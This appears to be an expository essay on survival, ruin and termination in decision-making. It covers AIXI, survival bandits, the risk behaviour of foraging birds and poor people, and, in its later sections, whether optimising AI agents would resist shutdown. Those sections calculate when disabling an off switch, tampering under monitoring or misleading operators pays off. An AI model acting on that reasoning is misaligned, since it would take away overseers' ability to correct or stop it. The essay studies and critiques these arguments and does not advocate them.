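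### Discounting as a chance of termination

An agent that earns 1 point a round, with a 1% chance that each round is its last, can expect 100 points in total. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 in a task that never ends has a discounted total of 100 points, because both sums are 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + .... We can therefore read a discount factor as a constant chance of termination. If an agent discounts and also faces a real chance of termination, we multiply its discount factor by its chance of surviving each round.

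Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A perilous action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the run ends before the reward arrives. The weight on rewards is one half in the first round and halves again in each later one. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the perilous action is worth only 2/3, because each round counts for a quarter as much as the one before. But if the reward arrived just before the possible ending, always choosing the perilous action would be worth 4/3, and the agent would prefer it.

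Although the two readings give the same value, they give the agent reason to do different things. Suppose the agent with a 1% chance of termination per round could halve that chance by giving up some of its reward. Halving the chance would double its expected total, so it would give up anything less than half its reward in every round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and no termination in its model would give up nothing, because a discount isn't an event it can prevent. A designer who expects runs to end at random can represent this in the discount or in the environment, but only the second choice gives the agent a reason to interfere with termination.

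Time limits blur the distinction during training. Programmers often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps just to restart the simulation. Many algorithms learn the value of a position by adding the reward they see to the discounted value of the next position, which they count as zero when the episode has ended. For example, if an agent earns 1 point a step indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.99, its position is worth 100. If its episodes are cut off after 100 steps, the program treats each cut-off as a real ending, and the agent can't see how much time has passed, its estimate settles at about 50, as if it had a 1% chance of termination at every step. An agent that underestimates its future rewards this way will also do too little to protect them. The programmer can avoid the error by using the estimated value of the next position at the cut-off instead of zero.

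An agent that can observe the current time step will learn that nothing after step 100 counts, which is true in its training. It may then gamble in the last few steps, like the coin-game player with one round left.

### AIXI and the missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies what termination is worth to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates the weights from experience and always takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run it, but researchers use it as a model of an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan.

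In each round AIXI acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Some of the programs it considers never produce another percept after a certain point, and no general method can find and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add to less than one. If a program gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible one 0.3, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies in that round. AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

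They compare this with a more familiar way to model death, as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same reward forever. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises return, provided the reward in the death state is zero. This is because assigning the missing probability to a "death percept" only adds terms that are multiplied by zero, which leaves the expected return unchanged. The value of zero therefore follows from leaving death out of the sum, without anyone having to choose it.

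The effect of shifting the rewards is therefore the same as in the ten-round case. Martin and colleagues prove it for AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death as long as some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative and such a fatal action is available, AIμ takes it. Moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 thus turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. (An agent that could earn exactly 0 in every round would be indifferent.)

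The paper's abstract calls the agent with positive rewards "dogmatically self-preserving", which is too strong. The theorem covers only certain death, and the same agent may accept a large risk of death. Suppose that in each round it can take a reward of 0.1 for certain or an even chance of receiving 1 or dying, and that each round counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the risk is worth 0.67, compared with 0.2 for always playing safe.

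Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might be useful because an agent that prefers to be dead would destroy itself once it became capable enough, perhaps before it became a danger to people. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end its run.

The result also depends on interpreting the missing probability as the probability of death. Nine years later, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong argument for this interpretation. They consider it just as natural to treat the missing part as ignorance, since the program has only stopped making predictions. One rule they examine, the Choquet integral, in effect assumes the worst about whatever is missing. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst is an endless run of zeros, so the agent behaves exactly as if it faced death. With rewards between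 −1 and 0, the worst is −1 in every round, so the agent has no reason to seek the missing part. Under this rule, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

### Learning only from survival

AIμ knows how dangerous each action is, but AIXI has to learn it. AIXI receives no percept after its own death, so it can learn only from rounds it survived.

Two of the environments the agent might be in produce the same percepts in the same proportions, but one kills it with a probability of 10% in every round and the other, its safe twin, never does. Each round the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. If the two start out equally likely, the agent's beliefs change as follows.

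| Rounds survived | Belief that the environment is risky | Estimated chance of death in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the environment is the risky one, the true chance of death stays at 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that no observation can shift the agent's odds toward the risky environment. Watching other agents die wouldn't help it tell the risky environment from the safe twin, which predicts those deaths equally well. Martin and colleagues also prove that, even in a risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero.

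This theorem assumes that the true environment is computable and that AIXI uses its standard weights. A more important limit is that an agent facing a 10% risk in every round will almost certainly die long before its estimate gets close to zero. Only about one in 200 would survive the 50 rounds in the table. An agent can have a real chance of surviving forever only if the true risk along its path falls towards zero, and then an estimate that tends to zero is correct. The worrying case is an agent that survives by luck for a long but limited time in an environment that is still dangerous. Its estimate is reasonable, because most agents with the same starting beliefs and the same record would be in the safe environment. But it will take risks that an agent with full information would refuse, and it will grow more confident each time it survives one.

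The theorem doesn't apply to actions that AIXI never takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. AIXI never jumps if it starts out sufficiently convinced that the fall would kill it. Its experiences are then the same whether the jump is fatal or harmless, so its belief about the cliff doesn't change. AIXI can become certain that it will go on living while still believing that a jump would kill it. It therefore loses its caution only about risks that it repeatedly takes and survives.

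A program trained over many episodes can learn more about termination, because the learning algorithm records how each episode ends and uses this in the next one.

### When trying something can be fatal

An agent with a budget can see it shrinking before it runs out, a warning that AIXI doesn't get. But the agent must use the same budget to learn. This is the survival bandit as *Open Problem* first posed it, with rewards that the agent doesn't know in advance. *Open Problem* asked how to measure the agent's performance, whether existing methods for cautious or budget-limited agents would carry over, and what strategy would be best.

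*Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, by Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, studies the version in which each arm has only two outcomes. Riou and colleagues argue that two outcomes are too few. If an arm can only win or lose 1 point, the arm with the highest average is also the safest, so the agent never has to choose between earning and surviving. They add a third outcome, in which the agent neither wins nor loses. In their main simulation, the agent starts with a budget of 9 and has three arms.

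| Arm | Loses 1 | No change | Gains 1 | Average | Chance of ruin if always played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| Quiet | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Losing | 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

The last column follows from a standard formula. If an arm gains more often than it loses, the chance of ever losing a budget of B is the ratio of the probability of a loss to the probability of a gain, raised to the power B. An agent that knew these figures would play the quiet arm until it had a comfortable reserve, then switch to the lively one.

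Riou and colleagues prove that an agent that doesn't know the arms' reward distributions can't do well in every case. In an ordinary bandit problem, good algorithms learn fast enough that the average loss per round from early mistakes shrinks toward zero. In the survival bandit, every policy has some set of arms on which another policy earns more, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

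The proof uses only the agent's first choice. With two arms, at least one has a probability of one half or less of being chosen first, and that arm may be the better one. Suppose the better arm wins 1 point 60% of the time and loses 1 otherwise, the other arm does the reverse, and the agent has a budget of 3 points. If the agent always plays the better arm, it has a 70.4% chance of surviving forever. If it tosses a coin for its first choice and plays the better arm from then on, the chance falls to 67.9%. Over a million rounds, this reduces its total by about 4,900 points on average. Without a survival constraint, the same coin toss would reduce it by 0.2 points on average.

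Since no policy is best everywhere, Riou and colleagues look for one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for every set of arms and better for some. They first make ruin unlikely by having the agent divide its budget among the arms, here 3 points each, and stop playing an arm once it has lost that arm's share. The agent is then ruined only if every arm loses its share, so the probability of ruin is the product of the arms' separate probabilities of losing their shares. For the three arms above, that is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. Even with this precaution, the risk is much higher than for an agent that knew the arms, which could have kept it close to 0.2%.

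As long as the agent gives each arm a share of its budget, no other policy has a lower chance of ruin for some arms without a higher one for others. This is true whatever the sizes of the shares, so this standard doesn't help the agent choose them. Riou and colleagues recommend equal shares when the agent knows nothing about the arms.

Under this rule, an agent may give up a good arm after a few unlucky rounds and never return to it, however large its budget grows. The full algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, corrects this. Among the arms still in play, it picks the one with the highest plausible average, which favours arms it has tried less often. When the budget passes a set level, the algorithm brings back the arms it had given up and starts again with larger shares. It does this again each time the budget grows by the same amount. In the simulation, the level was 810 points, ninety times the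 starting budget. The algorithm is Pareto-optimal in total reward if the level rises slowly with the number of rounds to be played.

Riou and colleagues ran each method 200 times for 20,000 rounds. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE was ruined in 4.5% of runs, while two standard bandit algorithms that ignore the budget were ruined in 10% and 30%. The version that never returns to an abandoned arm was ruined in 5.5%, but it earned about as little as the algorithm ruined in 30%, because it often kept playing an inferior arm to the end. The difference between 4.5% and 5.5% is only two runs and could easily be chance.

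The proof of Pareto-optimality covers rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Riou and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for any rewards between −1 and 1, but they could not prove it for this case, in which a ruined agent's budget can fall below zero by varying amounts. The guarantee also requires the agent to know how many rounds there will be, so that it can tell when its budget is too large to lose in the remaining rounds and then experiment freely. Without that information, the agent has to remain careful throughout, and they conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal.

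## Agents that maximise survival itself

A small bird in winter may need a certain amount of food by dusk to survive the night. If surviving the night is its only goal, food beyond that amount is worth nothing to it, whereas the trading program counts every extra dollar as return. Even so, the bird will also gamble in some situations, and its choices can look exactly like those of an agent that values survival only for the return it brings.

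### The energy-budget rule

Ecologists predict this bird's choices with the energy-budget rule, which goes back to Thomas Caraco and colleagues in 1980 and David Stephens in 1981. Given two food sources with the same average yield, the bird should choose the steadier one if the average covers its need and the more variable one if it doesn't.

Suppose one source yields exactly 8 units by dusk. The other also averages 8, but its yield follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The table gives the bird's chance of surviving the night.

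| Need by dusk | Certain source | Variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 69% |
| 10 | 0% | 31% |

With a need of 10, the certain source means certain death, so a 31% chance is the best the bird can get.

If a food source has average μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs R to survive, its chance of survival is Φ((μ − R)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. More variation lowers this chance when μ is above R and raises it when μ is below R. The bird will accept less food on average for a better chance of survival. If it needs 10, it prefers a variable source that averages 7 to the certain 8, because the variable source provides enough 23% of the time and the certain 8 never does. If it needs 6, it chooses the certain 8 over a variable source that averages 9, because the variable source would leave it short 23% of the time.

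A bird that chooses several times a day has to apply the rule again at each choice. Suppose it needs 10 units to survive the day, and that both morning and afternoon offer a choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 1 or 7. Two safe choices bring only 8. Two gambles bring enough only if both succeed, which happens 25% of the time. The bird does better to gamble in the morning and, if it wins, take the certain 4 in the afternoon, because it then survives 50% of the time. An observer who saw only the afternoon choice of a bird that had won in the morning would think the bird was cautious.

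### Do birds follow the rule?

Caraco's group tested the idea on yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a typical choice between a feeding station that gave four millet seeds on every visit and one that gave a varying number. The early results fitted the rule. Juncos tended to favour the fixed number when they were getting enough food and the varying number when they were running short.

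Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that most studies had not found this switch, even though journals had probably favoured positive results. The proportion of negative results had also grown over time. They argued that researchers should not have expected even the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because its predictions assumed that the animals knew all the probabilities.

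An animal has to learn these probabilities from experience. If a bird samples the variable source above sixteen times, the average it observes will be off by more than 1 unit about a third of the time. A bird that simply preferred the source with the higher observed average would then favour one of them, and an experimenter who knew that the true averages were equal might mistake this for an attitude to risk. Birds can learn well, though. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success and came within 5% of the best possible payoff.

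Memory can also produce caution unrelated to survival. By Weber's law, animals perceive amounts in relative terms, so their errors are larger for larger amounts. In an example from Robson, an animal remembers a reward of 2 as anything from 1 to 3 and a reward of 4 as anything from 2 to 6, but remembers a reward of 0 exactly. It recalls one value for each option and picks the higher one. Offered a certain 2 or an even chance of 0 or 4, it picks the certain 2 about 53% of the time, whether or not it is starving. The same theory predicts a preference for variable delays, and Kacelnik and Bateson describe birds that preferred a variable wait for water, averaging 15 seconds, to a fixed one.

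Bateson (2002) reports that an animal's attitude to risk seems to depend on its energy reserves, which aspect of the options varies, and how many options it has. The energy-budget rule covers only energy reserves. It describes what a well-informed survival maximiser should do, but on this evidence it predicts animal behaviour poorly.

### The desperation threshold in people

Some studies find that poor people avoid risk, while others find that they seek it out. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on decision making* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "desperation threshold" to explain this apparent conflict. The idea extends the starvation model to basic needs in general, including shelter and a respectable place in society. Well-being falls steeply when a person's resources drop just below what they need. At still lower levels, it reaches a "rock bottom",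 where losing more makes little difference. For example, a landlord can evict a tenant who pays 90% of the rent as well as one who pays nothing.

The model predicts that people just above the threshold will be unusually cautious and people below it unusually willing to gamble. It also predicts that risk-taking will vary more among the poor than among the rich, because a small change in a poor person's resources can move them across the threshold. The flat bottom has the same effect as limited liability in the coin game.

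In the laboratory, people behave much as the model predicts. Mishra and Lalumière had 115 Canadian students gather apples from trees with the same average yield but different variances. Students who gathered enough to "survive the week" earned $2. The less likely they were to gather enough from the steadier tree, the more often they chose the variable one. Pietras and Hackenberg found a similar switch in three American adults, who earned money only if they collected enough points in a block of trials. Many of these experiments had fewer than twenty participants, but most compared each person's choices under both conditions, so personality differences can't explain the switch. The results only partly matched the model in a study of 235 American students who played against a fictitious competitor. Both sexes preferred the fixed option when ahead, but only the men preferred the variable one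 when behind.

These experiments show that people can work out when a gamble will help them reach a target, but not that people value survival. "Surviving the week" mattered only for the $2, so a participant who wanted only money would have made the same choices.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Three of the researchers who developed the model followed 232 French and 240 British adults for a year, repeatedly asking them about their resources and about hypothetical gambles worth up to €800. The most extreme risk-takers and risk-avoiders both had fewer resources than people in between, and poorer people's choices varied more. The predicted pattern was clearer when the researchers measured resources by people's own sense of whether they had enough rather than by income.

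The stakes are larger when farmers choose crops. Kunreuther and Wright studied farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South, who could grow their own food or a cash crop such as jute or cotton. Growing the cash crop often provided more food on average, but it made the yearly supply two to three times as variable in Bangladesh and four to five times as variable in the South. Medium-sized farms planted a smaller share of their land with cash crops than large farms did, but the share was high again on the smallest farms. This pattern fits the model, though small farms may differ from larger ones in other ways.

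A sudden loss gives better evidence of cause. After an unexpected flood in Australia, homeowners with large losses took more risk in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses were just above the water. One study found that Americans and Japanese who depended on a monthly payment took more risks as payday approached, but another found no such change in two groups of Americans with relatively low incomes.

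de Courson and colleagues acknowledge that their search for studies was not systematic and probably favoured supporting ones. They also discuss a deeper problem. If researchers don't know where a person's threshold lies, they can explain either more or less risk-taking after a loss. The model does rule out some patterns, such as the most risk-taking at middling levels of wealth, and studies that measure the threshold beforehand test it more strictly.

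How much risk very poor people take depends heavily on whether they have anything left to lose. James Holland Jones, an earth-system scientist quoted by Stanford University, argues that the poorest people have everything to lose and are closest to losing it, and his group's model predicts that they will be especially averse to risk. A family that has missed the rent but still has food is below one threshold and just above another, so it might take risks to make up the rent but avoid any that could leave it without food.

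### From survival to expected utility

Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, started with an agent that maximises its probability of survival and derived expected-utility behaviour from that. In expected-utility theory, a person gives each outcome a utility, weights that utility by the outcome's probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Economists usually start instead with a person's preferences and ask whether they satisfy the theory's rules.

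In the model, as Robson describes it, the agent chooses a gamble in each period and dies if its wealth is no longer positive. Its only goal is to be alive at the end. Let Sₜ(w) be its chance of this with wealth w at time t, if it chooses as well as possible. For a gamble that changes wealth by xᵢ with probability pᵢ,

Sₜ(w) = max Σ pᵢ · Sₜ₊₁(w + xᵢ).

S is 0 for an agent without wealth and 1 for any agent that reaches the end alive. The sum has the form of an expected utility in which the utility of wealth is the chance of surviving from then on.

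Suppose an agent must win or lose $1 on a fair coin in each of three periods. Its chance of survival is 37.5% if it starts with $1, 75% with $2, 87.5% with $3 and 100% with $4. These percentages are its utilities. If it has $2 and is offered an extra fair $1 bet before the first period, accepting would lower its chance of survival from 75% to 62.5%, the average of 37.5% and 87.5%. It therefore refuses, as a risk-averse person would. But if it had $1 and faced an unavoidable bill of $2, it would accept almost any bet that might cover it.

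The central condition of expected-utility theory is the independence axiom. As Okasha (2011) states it in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, an agent that prefers a to b must also prefer a gamble that gives a with probability p and c otherwise to the same gamble with b in place of a. A survival maximiser satisfies the axiom because c adds the same amount to the chance of survival in both gambles.

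The argument assumes that the goal is a single probability, which always equals the average of the chances that follow each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It also assumes that past gambles affect the future only through wealth. If losing a bet also made later bets less favourable, utility would depend on more than wealth. The survival must also be the agent's own.

That last condition fails when we ask which types of animal natural selection favours. Robson gives the example of a species that faces snowy or clear winters with equal probability. White animals survive only snowy winters and dark ones only clear winters. An individual has a 50% chance of surviving either way, but an all-white or all-dark line will eventually die out. A line in which each animal turns white with probability one half loses about half its members every winter and can carry on. The mixture is better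 than either colour alone, although under the independence axiom mixing two equally good options can't improve on them. Okasha concludes that evolution under risk is closer to theories without this axiom.

Levy considers the probability that a line of descent never dies out. Maximising this probability also implies a kind of risk aversion that economists often assume, in which people are willing to risk roughly the same share of their wealth whether they are rich or poor.

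We can't use Karni and Schmeidler's result to infer a survival goal from expected-utility behaviour, because the return maximiser in the survival bandit also weights the value of each outcome by its probability. *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game* makes the corresponding point about a firm that maximises its discounted dividends before ruin. The firm's utility function for decisions under uncertainty comes from the solution to its dividend problem.

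### Telling the two goals apart

The bird maximises only its chance of survival, while a second agent maximises only the food it collects. The second agent scores one point for each unit of food, even on its last day, and expects to collect more tomorrow if it lives. When two food sources have the same average yield, both agents choose the one with the better chance of survival.

An agent that maximises survival and one that maximises food can choose differently when surviving means giving up food. In the examples above, the bird gave up 1 unit of food on average to raise its chance of survival by 23 percentage points. A food maximiser will do the same if it expects to collect more than about 4.4 units later, since 23% of 4.4 is about 1.

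| Agent | Need of 6: certain 8 or variable 9 | Need of 10: certain 8 or variable 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to survive | Certain 8 | Variable 7 |
| Wants food, with 20 units to come | Certain 8 | Variable 7 |
| Wants food, with nothing to come | Variable 9 | Certain 8 |

In the first two rows, both agents are cautious when the need is low and gamble when it is high, so their behaviour near ruin doesn't reveal which goal they have. An experimenter has to remove the later food to tell the goals apart, and see whether the agent still gives something up to survive.

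The last round of the coin game is a test of this kind. With $1 left, a return maximiser flips the gold coin, while an agent that only wants to remain solvent takes silver. But the observer has to know what survival requires, because if the player needed $11 to live on afterwards, even a survival maximiser would flip gold.

The amount of food an agent must give up for a better chance of survival also matters. An agent that values survival at, say, half a unit of food would not give up a whole unit to raise its chance of survival by 23 percentage points. With a need of 6, an experimenter could instead offer a choice between the certain 8 and a variable source averaging 8.1. Choosing the certain source then means giving up only 0.1 units on average and raises the chance of survival by 30 points, so an agent with nothing left to collect will choose it if it values survival at more than about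 a third of a unit.

An agent that gives up return to survive may also be making a mistake, as Oprea's cash-hoarding participants probably were. It may still expect to earn more later, or it may be following a habit from settings where surviving increased its return. An experimenter would have to check that the agent understands there is nothing left to earn before concluding that it values survival for its own sake.

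## From avoiding ruin to resisting shutdown

An agent that gives up reward to keep its budget above zero behaves as though continuing is worth something to it. The survival bandit doesn't show that such an agent would also stop people from switching it off. Its agent only chooses among ordinary actions, such as a steady trade and a volatile one. None of these can change the rule that ends the run, so the agent never has to decide whether to resist shutdown.

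We can add such a decision to the coin game. If a player has $1, three rounds left and capped losses, removing the rule that ends the run at zero would raise expected final wealth from about $6.88 to about $10.88. If losses count in full, removing the rule gains the player nothing, because the player always takes silver and is never at risk. So even an agent that wants to maximise its return and can lose its future has a reason to interfere only under further conditions, such as the cap on losses here.

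### The argument in full

The argument that an optimiser will resist shutdown needs six claims:

1. The agent can still earn reward in the future.
2. It will earn more by continuing than by stopping.
3. Some action open to it lowers the chance of shutdown.
4. That action costs the agent less than it gains.
5. Nothing else would serve its objective equally well.
6. The system really does maximise an objective of this kind.

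Suppose a program earns 1 point per round, and before each round after the first, its operator has a 1% chance of shutting it down permanently. Over T rounds, its expected total is (1 − 0.99ᵀ)/0.01 points. If it disables its off switch without losing any points, it earns T points.

| Rounds | Switch left alone | Switch disabled | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
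| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 1,000 | 900.0 |

The incentive to disable the switch grows quickly with the length of the run, because a longer run gives the operator more chances to use the switch and each shutdown cancels more rounds. For short runs, doubling the length roughly quadruples the value of disabling the switch.

The program in this example does not fear shutdown and earns no score for staying on. But the example assumes all six claims, and critics have challenged each of them.

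### Does the agent gain by continuing?

Many tasks offer no further reward once they are done. An assistant scored on a single answer has a horizon of one round, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. Heavy discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch is worth only about 0.83 points, even if the run could last forever. A designer could therefore weaken the incentive by making the agent short-sighted, but such an agent would also neglect whatever the principal cares about in later rounds.

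Continuing must also be worth more than stopping, which depends on the reward baseline and on why the operator uses the switch. In the table, shutdowns are random. Suppose instead that the operator shuts the program down exactly when its work turns harmful, so that each later round would lose a point instead of earning one. If the program leaves the switch alone, its expected score is still 63.4 points. If it disables the switch, it gets an expected 63.4 good rounds followed by 36.6 bad ones, for a total of 26.8 points. The program therefore does better with a working switch, provided that its objective counts the harm. A program that earns a point every round regardless of harm would still score higher by disabling the switch.

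Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar point about requests. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, so an agent that cares about those results will often want to comply. Thorstad mainly asks whether it is hard to build competent agents that would shut down when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent with those goals has a strong reason to stop. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, and that survival may help with one without helping with the whole set if another is to respect what people want.

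This is a good objection to the claim that almost any agent would resist. It is much weaker if the agent is indifferent to the harm or confident that the operator has made a mistake. Thorstad thinks that people who expect resistance need to defend the assumption that agents would be so unconcerned or confused, and the calculation with the switch does not support it.

### Can it prevent the shutdown, and at what price?

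A program that can only output chess moves can't affect its own off switch. *The Veto Variable* says that an agent in this position has a "regret" instead of an incentive, because it would do better without human oversight but can't do anything worthwhile to avoid it. Whether a system has such an action available depends on what its designers have connected it to.

An agent can also lower the chance of shutdown without tampering with the off switch. *The Veto Variable* mentions removing the people in charge, influencing them, becoming indispensable to them and complying with their wishes, and argues that the agent would choose by comparing what it would have to give up for each. Compliance may well require giving up the least, since operators rarely switch off a program that does what they ask. An agent with a real incentive to avoid shutdown can therefore respond by doing good work.

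A program that tries to disable the switch also risks getting caught. Suppose that if the attempt fails, the operator shuts the program down after its first round. With five rounds to play, the attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than 97.5% of the time. With 100 rounds, that threshold falls to 63%, and with 1,000 rounds a success rate of 10% is enough. The same monitoring can therefore deter a program with few rounds to play but not one with many.

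Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it always helps predict behaviour. In many situations, no option gives the agent more power in every relevant sense. For example, disabling a shutdown switch might give a trading program more time but cost it half its money. Tarsney thinks the idea is more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that gained such power would no longer risk failing to disable the switch or being punished for it later.

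### Could something else do the job?

Suppose the program's objective is the total number of points earned by anyone, and that a replacement takes over after a shutdown. If the replacement earns 0.9 points a round, disabling the switch adds only 3.7 points over 100 rounds, instead of 36.6. If it earns 1.1 points a round, disabling the switch reduces the total by 3.7 points, so the objective favours shutdown. Bostrom gives an example of this kind when he remarks that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

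None of this helps if the objective counts only the reward this program itself collects. Reinforcement learning usually scores the agent's own run, so a system that learned to maximise exactly that score would gain nothing from a replacement's success. People who want an agent to accept replacement therefore have to consider whose results its objective counts, as well as which ones.

### Coffee and safeguards

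The claim that real systems would maximise such an objective led to a well-known public argument in 2019. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" for *Scientific American*. They argued that people's drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, and that intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine those drives.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in an online debate that no such drive was necessary. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. The best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. Russell had already summed up the idea as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell,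 Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats.

Russell is right about the toy problem, because pressing the button there carries no penalty and only fetching coffee is rewarded. If pressing it carried even a small penalty, it would not be worthwhile when the chance of shutdown was low enough. LeCun replied that no sensible person would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding terms that act as safeguards.

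Such a term can work in the switch example if the penalty is large enough. If the program loses 40 points for touching the switch, it will leave the switch alone with 100 rounds to play, because disabling it gains only 36.6 points. With 106 rounds, disabling it gains 40.5 points, so the program will do it despite the penalty. The designer also has to cover other ways of preventing a shutdown, such as misleading the operator. The two men therefore disagreed largely about how difficult it is to write a good objective, which a toy problem can't settle.

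### What most reward functions favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace this argument with theorems. They asked what we can predict about an optimal agent's behaviour if we know its environment but not its reward function.

Suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. Each of these four end states gives the agent a fixed reward for every round it spends there, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward per round. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases, one of the rooms does, so the agent avoids shutdown.

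Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say optimal agents "tend to" avoid shutdown if at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding it as favour choosing it. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions look nothing like the game's score, but most still make it best not to die immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of different end states.

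The proofs rely on a symmetry. The options on one side of the fork must include a copy of the options on the other side, once we relabel the states. A single shutdown state easily meets this condition, because any other state in which the agent can stay forever is a copy of it. For agents that discount future rewards, the proofs need a stricter symmetry, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. If the three rooms lie at the end of a corridor, for example, an agent that cares only about the next state compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is better in half of the rearrangements.

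An agent that maximises a long-run average also disregards any finite loss, because the loss averages out to zero over endless rounds. It would give up a thousand rounds of reward to disable a switch, whereas an agent with a limited horizon might not give up one.

The "power" in the title means the return an agent could achieve from a state, averaged over many possible goals. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state offers an average of 1/2 per round, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places offers 2/3. More power doesn't always make an action better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but the more powerful path is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

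The theorems don't give the probability that a real AI system will resist shutdown, because the count gives every rearrangement equal weight and designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't prove that future superintelligent systems will seek power. They still expect agents that maximise average reward to prevent people from deactivating them if they physically can.

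### Objections to the counting

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that rearrangements of an agent's values don't influence the agent. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, no matter how many agents with rearranged values would not. The number of such agents matters only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad compares this to a person who helps an old lady across the street. There are many ways to harm her, but that doesn't make it likely that the person could have grown up wanting to.

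Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the example of the fork, if Dreamland had nine states, it would contain the highest reward in nine-twelfths of the rearrangements. By the same reasoning as before, agents would tend to enter Dreamland. If we think an intelligent agent would see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, we have to give up the idea that each state's reward is independent of the others.

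A defender of the theorems can reply that Dreamland offers the agent choices and shutdown doesn't. If a shut-down agent passed through nine states without any control over them, it would get their average reward rather than the highest, so the larger number of states wouldn't favour shutdown. Thorstad's example is still damaging, because an agent in Dreamland has many options but threatens no one. An agent can therefore want to keep its options open without wanting power over people.

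Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* found no bias towards survival in agents with random desires. *The Veto Variable* reports that Gallow did find biases towards preserving one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

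*The Veto Variable* answers that its own argument doesn't depend on random desires. If a goal takes 100 rounds of operation, a shutdown after 50 makes it harder to achieve, whatever agents with other goals would want. This is correct, and the calculation with the switch works the same way. But the argument assumes a goal that requires the agent's continued operation, and Gallow's random agents may not have such a goal. *The Veto Variable* also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

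### Goals learned in training

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to "retargetable" decision procedures, whose choices change when we change what they aim at. The paper shows that many quite different procedures are retargetable, and that being retargetable is enough to produce the same tendencies.

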